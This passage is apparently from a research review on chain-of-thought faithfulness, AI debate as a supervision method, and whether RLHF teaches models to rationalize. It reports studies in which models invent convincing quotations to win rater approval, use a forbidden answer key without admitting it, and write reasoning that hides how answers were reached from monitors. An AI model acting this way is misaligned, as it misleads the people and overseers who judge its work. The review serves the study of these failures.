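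The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing the activations changed hardly more answers than pushing them in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of the deciding in the chain of thought.

### Strong beliefs and assigned identities

A model can also lean toward an answer more or less strongly before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li measured this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) by having three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. They counted a belief as strong if the model put most of its probability on one option. They then let the models reason and compared the results.

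In the main case studied, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, the model usually kept its strong initial beliefs after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong. That isn't necessarily a bias, since someone with good grounds for confidence should not change their mind easily. The content of the reasoning is more suggestive of bias. When its belief was strong, the model wrote shorter chains, used more of each chain to explain the favored answer, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. This looks like motivated reasoning, though an obvious answer also takes less explaining.

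Wan and colleagues separate two places where a belief could do harm. If Q is the question, B the belief, R the reasoning and A the answer, then

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

The first factor is the chance of writing a particular chain of thought, and the second is the chance of giving a particular answer after writing it. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, most of the error came from the first factor. The chain supported the wrong answer, and the model then gave that answer. A monitor that only checked whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have missed these errors.

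Reasoning helped all three models on algebra, raising their accuracy from 22–29% to 34–53%, but slightly hurt Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. Wan and colleagues expected reasoning to help more when they supplied the relevant facts, because the model would then depend less on its prior beliefs. In their comparison, it did help more for two of the three models.

Some weaknesses seem to persist whether or not the model reasons. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models evaluate sources. With thinking on or off, the models treated sources reporting impossible statistics almost exactly like sources reporting valid ones.

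Researchers can also give a model a motive by assigning it a persona. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with eight personas based on political and demographic traits. The personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate numerical evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Prompts intended to remove the bias mostly failed.

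These are the largest effects Dash and colleagues found, not typical ones. It is also unclear whether the bias is the model's own, since a model playing a partisan who misreads a table may be imitating that person accurately. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models without assigning them personas, and the models did not show the human pattern.

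Asking a model to take a professional role can have a similar effect. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarized court decisions in roles such as judge, prosecutor or attorney. They chose facts and arguments that suited the role, even when the prompt asked for balance. Little and Nunnari found that people also used evidence selectively when they had to argue for an assigned side.

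### Easy questions and hard ones

The best evidence on large reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer using a probe that read the activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a monitor model that reported whether the text so far indicated an answer.

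On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. In 215 of 522 responses by R1 (41%), the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one of these responses, to a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

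On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods began near chance on R1's reasoning and improved together, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. Boppana and colleagues score the mismatch by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor grows. A score near 0 means that they improve at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

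How hard a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones, in a comparison of R1 and four smaller models trained on its outputs. As models improve, they will probably settle early on an answer to more of the questions in any fixed benchmark.

Even on the easier benchmark, R1's expressions of doubt tended to accompany real uncertainty. It backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization about half as often per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in other responses. On a question about Python 3, it first favored the answer that is correct for Python 2. When its reasoning identified the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

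Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer if it does need to reason, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They used mathematics, logic and science problems and kept only the responses where reasoning had clearly helped. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually rose abruptly at a single sentence. For GPT-OSS 20B on one set of mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

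The jump came after 13–23% of the chain for Google's Gemma 4, and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. The models often considered and dropped other answers before the jump. Afterward they kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer rarely changed. The reasoning before the jump did produce the answer, so the models hadn't chosen it before they started writing. But a reader who takes the later checks at face value will think the model tested its answer more thoroughly than it did.

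To confirm this, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is not quite fair, because they deleted everything after the jump in the first case but left the earlier reasoning intact in the second. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

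A model may need to reason to solve a hard problem and still reason unsoundly. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asked for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have carefully examined the constraints and concluded, correctly, that only *n* = 1 works. All three reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. A shortcut like this shows that the stated proof is inadequate, but not that the model had its answer before it began.

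### Rates by task, measure and model generation

| Task | Models | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and easy science | A 175-billion-parameter model, 2023 | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning short | About 44% on algebra, 2% on easy science | Lanham and colleagues |
| Anachronisms and social behavior | Five small models, 2024 | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | 0–14% | Cox and colleagues |
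| Logical deduction | The same five models | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | 0–20% | Cox and colleagues |
| Reversed factual comparisons | 15 models, 2024–2025 | Pairs with systematically contradictory answers | 0.04–13.49% | Arcuschin and colleagues |
| Exam and science questions with hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Influential hints that the model acknowledged | 25% and 39% | Chen and colleagues, as reported by Young |
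| Exam and science questions with hints | 12 reasoning models, 2025–2026 | Influential hints that the model acknowledged | 39.7–89.9% | Young |
| Exam questions, mostly recall | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Responses in which a probe was at least 90% sure throughout | 41% | Boppana and colleagues |
| Mathematics, logic and science that required reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B, 2025 | Share of the reasoning written before the answer settled | 43–68% | Scalena and colleagues |
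| The same problems | Gemma 4, 2026 | Share of the reasoning written before the answer settled | 13–23% | Scalena and colleagues |

These results can't be combined into one overall rate, partly because they are shares of different things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in 75% of the answers that hints had changed, while its 0.04% is a share of all the question pairs. If hints changed 20% of a model's answers and it left out the hint in 75% of those, then 15% of its answers to hinted questions would have an undisclosed cause. That figure would still not cover questions without hints.

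Other published figures are not frequencies. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained a probe to detect reasoning steps written only for show, and reports an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 for mathematics, coding, tool use and exam questions. The AUC would be the same whether such steps made up 5% of the reasoning or 50%.

Trends over time also depend on the measure. The newer models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested mostly contradicted themselves less than the older ones, but Boppana and colleagues found that more capable models tend to settle earlier on the same questions. An average over many questions would mostly depend on how many were easy for the model. All the studies in the table used benchmarks or questions written for the purpose, so they don't show how often models settle early in everyday use.

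## Do AI debaters argue for answers they do not believe?

AI debaters often argue for answers they would not give if asked directly. Most experiments assign opposite answers to two copies of the same model, so one copy usually has to defend an answer the model would otherwise reject. Debate therefore does not prevent conclusion-first justification, but its proponents expect competition to make such justification harmless, because an equally knowledgeable opponent can point out what a one-sided case leaves out.

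The evidence for AI debates is strongest when debaters can support their arguments with quotations that a program checks. It is weaker for questions where such quotations aren't available, and mixed when the judge is another AI model.

### The original protocol

Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate. Developers would have two models debate many questions before a human judge and reward the winner of each debate. After training, a user could take a model's opening answer without running the debate.

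In this design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope training would lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. That depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

Their prime-counting example shows why refuting a lie might be easy. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. For a range of a trillion numbers, this takes about 40 rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and check one number. A false total will lose however eloquent Alice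 is, as long as Bob can always tell which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

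Bob needs to find only one flaw, even if Alice gave several arguments. This works well for a chain of steps, where one false step breaks the argument, but less well for many weak pieces of evidence, like the ten items in the earlier calculation, because each piece may be true. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack any overstatement.

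They also ran a small experiment in which one player had to be honest and the other had to lie. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit before play began, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one. Making a liar fix its conclusion in advance can therefore help the judge, because the liar can't adapt its answer to what the opponent reveals.

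### Assigned sides, chosen sides and turn order

Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in that experiment so that a win for the honest player would show that honesty was the better strategy. Most later researchers have assigned sides too. Kenton and colleagues compared four versions that differed in who picks the answer and whether anyone argues back.

| Version | Who picks the answer | Opponent | Does the choice tell the judge anything? |
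|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Researchers, who give each debater one answer | Yes | No |
| Open debate | One debater, and the other gets the remaining answer | Yes | Yes, if the judge knows who chose and the model is usually right |
| Consultancy | Researchers, who assign the wrong answer half the time | No | No |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | No | Yes, if the model is usually right |

Turn order also varies. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can respond to the first speaker's latest argument and gets the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's argument after seeing only the earlier rounds. Irving and colleagues foresaw that going first or second might be an advantage, so they suggested simultaneous turns or playing each debate twice with the order reversed.

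The judge's instructions can differ too. Under the original proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, so the best debaters would never lie if lies are easy enough to expose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) dropped that rule.

### Debate compared with consultancy

Kenton and colleagues report that early debate experiments, which used human debaters and only one or two turns, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues later got good results with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

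Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo debated reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

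| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, because consultants improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Debaters improved more at arguing for right answers, perhaps because the debater with the right answer could use its added skill to expose flaws in the other's argument.

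Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, but they were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance. This fits Milgrom's finding that a skeptical reader can learn the truth from someone with a stake in the outcome who can hide evidence but not fake it. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

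An opponent also helps by bringing up evidence that the other side would rather hide. When people judged consultancies wrongly, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that Michael and colleagues saw something similar with human consultants, who caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

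Khan and colleagues found that the debaters in this experiment often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing more plausible wrong answers. They attribute some of the advantage of arguing for the truth to RLHF, which had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Models trained to win debates might not concede so readily.

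Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on every task, but they note that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks, the advantage was small or absent.

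Their results for open consultancy are more relevant to everyday use. Judges were just as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges accepted the debater's chosen answer slightly less often when it was right, but rejected it much more often when it was wrong.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for training. Suppose a model picks the right answer 80% of the time, and judges accept 90% of a consultant's answers whether they are right or wrong. Then 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same share as before judging. If judges in an open debate accept 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, 13% of the accepted answers are wrong.

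In open debate, a debater that argues against its own belief can help the judge reject a wrong answer. The first debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly. If that answer is wrong, a second copy of the same model has to argue for the right one, even though it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

### Debaters whose beliefs researchers measured first

In these experiments, "lying" meant defending the wrong answer, but a model might sincerely believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the debaters' beliefs before any debate. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realizes that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

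Carro and colleagues put 300 questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. A belief here means only a stable answer, and they call their method relatively weak.

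They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

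The prompt told the models that their goal was to win, so switching was a sensible strategy even if their beliefs hadn't changed. Their switching shows that a debater who is free to choose a side may still argue against its belief. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by using the answer that the model gave outside the debate, before it had anyone to persuade.

In the debates, each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective and not to play the vindictive person or any other character. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings.

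Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If one debater's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it.

The paper shows the size of this gap in charts, but its text gives enough information to estimate a rough minimum for Claude Sonnet 4. In sequential debates, o3 had an overall rating of 107.6 and Claude had 6.0, yet their ratings were almost identical when each argued for its own beliefs. If an overall rating is roughly the average of a model's ratings for and against its beliefs, arguing against its beliefs must have lowered Claude's rating by at least 100 points. The drop was relatively small for o3 and Gemini.

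The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that a single debater had written on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat judged the arguments against the debater's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also rated them as slightly more aggressive, picking the argument for the debater's belief as the less attacking one in about 54% of pairs.

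### Can the better argument lose?

Carro and colleagues call these last two results paradoxical. They suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, which may seem higher in quality, but the researchers are unsure whether this applies to AI.

The results are compatible because one judge read whole debates and decided which side was right, while a different judge read single arguments and decided which was clearer or had more evidence. A side may therefore write the better arguments and still lose the debate.

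The side a model believes may also win because the judge already agrees with it. In sequential debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict on a question about 86% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. For example, one question asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and most AI models would presumably say no.

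Suppose the side Haiku favored matched the debater's belief on 70% of questions. The debater arguing for its belief would then win

0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14 ≈ 64%

of the time, which is equivalent to a gap of about 100 Elo points. The judge's own opinions could therefore produce a gap as large as the minimum for Claude, even if believing a position did nothing to make a model's arguments more persuasive. Having each debater argue both sides doesn't solve this, because a model's belief stays on the same side of the question.

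The prompts in the sequential debates and consultancies may have made matters worse by telling the models to persuade a judge who held the opposing outlook, when the judge who read the arguments was neutral. Arguments meant to appeal to a vindictive listener may have sounded worse to a neutral one.

Researchers could test this by also measuring the judge's beliefs and looking only at questions where the judge and debater disagree. If debaters still did better when arguing for what they believed, that would be much stronger evidence that sincerity helps. For now, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It does suggest that someone who rates arguments one at a time, for clarity and evidence, might favor positions the model rejects.

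### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Judges picked a statement, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and then picked again.

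Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The reported percentages are enough to calculate how many people changed their minds in each direction.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

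The consultant changed many minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate changed fewer minds, but mostly those of people who were wrong. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an opponent can make assigned arguments useful to a human reader. The effect was modest, though, and with only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing.

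Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and changed that of three other large models by about three points or less. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy for the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

So the people improved more, but they did not end up more accurate than the larger AI judges, which were right 79–96% of the time after the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had already learned many of the facts in training, so the debates could add little. The AI judges that Khan and colleagues used could not have learned beforehand what happened in the stories, so a debate could give them much more new information.

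The researchers also gave AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the prompt. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%, while a consultant raised it from 11% to 21%. A debate always includes a case for what the judge already thinks, and the judge may accept that case and dismiss the other, much as people do when they read studies of the death penalty. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its accuracy from 4% to 20%. The prompts told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

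### False arguments that are too long to refute

Bob can win the debate about prime numbers only if he always knows which half of the range contains Alice's error. Finding the right half can take far more work than knowing her total is wrong. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated counterintuitive physics questions, the researcher Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

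Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of those thousand claims is false. The honest debater knows the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding its factors. But if neither debater can factor the number, the honest one can only guess which range to challenge, and will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

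In this case, the honest debater could just show the judge the test, but on other questions it may have no such shortcut. The original proposal treats a failure to refute an argument as good evidence for it, which is a mistake here. Even knowing what the dishonest debater believes about each step would not help, since it can sincerely think that each range is almost certainly empty and lie only about the conclusion. Michael and colleagues left open whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice, to be tested in future debates on harder questions.

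*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is impossible in practice for all but small problems. The paper's protocols require only a polynomial number of steps from the honest debater, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. They help with questions that a step-by-step procedure of manageable length can settle, but not when a debater knows that a conclusion is false and has no such procedure for locating the error.

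The same three researchers address obfuscated arguments more directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover gains roughly the size of the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses if it is wrong.

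In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 99.9% is too low, its average gain is

0.999 × (1 − 0.999) + 0.001 × (0 − 0.999) = 0.

If the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't gain from it. But if the estimator had carelessly assigned 50% probability to a range the prover knew was empty, the prover would have gained 0.5.

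An honest estimator therefore needs probabilities whose errors the prover can't detect, but it doesn't need to know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that the prover's expected gain in each round is less than a small amount δ if, except by δ, its way of choosing challenges can't tell the true answers apart from answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. The estimator can find such probabilities with about as much computation as the prover uses.

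An honest prover's argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not change the conclusion. The argument from a thousand ranges is not stable. If every range has a 99.9% chance of being empty, we should expect one factor, but if every range has a 100% chance, the number is prime. Even if the number were prime, an honest prover who had only this argument might be unable to win. The protocol thus protects judges from unstable arguments for false conclusions, but it also sometimes rejects unstable arguments for true ones.

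## Does rating explanations teach models to rationalize?

Rating explanations can teach a model to rationalize, because a rater sees the explanation but not what produced the answer. Experiments on small models have found signs of this under artificial conditions. They don't show how large the effect is in the RLHF that AI companies use, and the best-known experiment had flaws that probably exaggerated it. Raters' own reasons are also unreliable, since many raters will explain a choice they did not make.

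### What a rater can't see

Raters and reward models usually score only the text, and their scores can push a model toward hiding how it got its answer. Suppose a model can solve a problem by calculating, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, or by copying from an answer key it was told not to use, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. To discourage copying, a rater gives one point for a right answer and takes off half a point if the explanation admits to copying. On average, calculating earns 0.6 points, and copying and admitting it earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Copying and then writing out a calculation earns 0.9, so training favors copying without admitting it.

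If the rater didn't object to copying, the model would earn 0.9 whether or not it admitted copying, so it would have no incentive to hide it. The incentive arises when raters care how a model reaches its answers but can judge this only from what the model writes.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "faithfulness bias" to mean a reward model's tendency to favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. It cites evidence from James Chua and Owain Evans about models trained with reward models that score the whole chain of thought. Every model tested preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every cue.

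### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people they are right without making them right more often. Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages by naming one of two options and then arguing for it, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programming problems, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

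The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
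| Change in outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each reading question had two options, so the model picked the same wrong option both times, and only its argument changed.

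The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more convincing afterward. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the earlier version gave a vague argument, while the later version made up quotations with figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. A rater agreed with the later version because of the statistics. The model also became better at selecting real evidence. In a story about beings called Belphins, it wrongly argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines that seemed to support this. Like the owner's list of signs about box B, such quotations can pass a fact-check and still mislead. The model's programs also became harder to read, and one passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

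In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and ignored the arguments. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The arguments for answers to the reading questions were generally unconvincing and left people unsure. This suggests that the persuasive arguments came from rewarding what looked right rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

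The experiment measured how well the arguments persuaded people, not whether they were faithful. However, the arguments with made-up quotations at least look like rationalization, because the model wrote its answer first, and a quotation it made up afterward is unlikely to have led to that answer.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

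### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that both reward models scored the reading answers without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no basis for scoring whether the answer was right.

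The model in training also received too little text, because the code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to its first 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can usually only guess and then write a convincing argument for its guess.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, each resulting model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In this extreme case of conclusion-first justification, an option's position determined the answer, as with the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, and the model argued for whatever was in that position.

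They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Either the newer model or reasoning before answering could explain this. They lacked the computing power to test the two separately, so we don't know whether making a model reason before it answers protects against this failure.

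Wen and colleagues told the critics that the passages were missing by design, because real raters also lack time to check long texts. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentioned this, and that the judges in the earlier debate experiments had other help, such as checked quotations. They also found that the paper's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

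The critics did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the model with the task-specific reward model. Even their improved model was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether RLHF made its arguments for those wrong answers more persuasive. The original result is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when a model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, but weak evidence of how large the effect is when both have the information they need.

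Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products that companies trained on user feedback.

### Using a forbidden solution without admitting it

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up a test much like the answer-key example. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an algebra problem and a "math book" with three problems and solutions to two of them. One solution was for the problem the model had to solve, and the prompt told the model not to use the solutions. To see whether the model used it anyway, they replaced that solution with an unrelated one and measured how much accuracy fell.

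They also tested which replies a publicly available reward model would score highly. For each of 200 problems, another model wrote a wrong reply, a correct reply that didn't mention the solution, and a correct reply that admitted using it. The reward model scored the replies that admitted it lower only when the prompt prohibited using the solutions. Without the prohibition, both kinds of correct reply scored well.

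In another setting, the model chose between "he" and "she" (or a similar pair) for a sentence about a customer and someone in a named profession, such as a toolmaker. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. For comparison, the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

They then had the model write 16 replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This shows which replies the reward model favors before anyone trains a model on its scores.

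| | A single reply | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Algebra:** correct, with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| **Algebra:** correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| **Algebra:** acknowledged the solution, when it was in the prompt | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **Pronouns:** stereotyped, with the profession named | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| **Pronouns:** stereotyped, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
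| **Pronouns:** acknowledged a stereotype, with the profession named | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Ferreira and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the reward model promotes answers that depend on the cue without promoting honesty about it. On algebra, accuracy rose by 18.4 points while the acknowledgment rate fell. But most of the rise in accuracy wasn't due to copying, because accuracy rose even more without the solution, and the advantage from having it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. Acknowledgments fell from about seven replies to four out of 254, which is within the variation between runs. The clearer result is that the reward model consistently favored correct replies, many of which had probably used the forbidden solution, almost always without acknowledging it. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, selection did increase the advantage from having the solution, from 11.8 points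 to 17.5.

On the pronoun task, selection clearly made the answers more biased. Naming the profession raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.6 points in single replies and by 20.9 points after selection. Acknowledgments rose more slowly, but after selection, naming the profession still raised them by 22.2 points, about as much as it raised stereotyped answers. The automatic grader that counted acknowledgments matched the researchers' labels only 79% of the time on this task. So these averages don't show that selection made the model hide its bias more.

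Comparing individual replies gives better evidence. The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and did not mention the cue. On both tasks, the number of unfaithful explanations rose steadily as the reward model chose from more replies.

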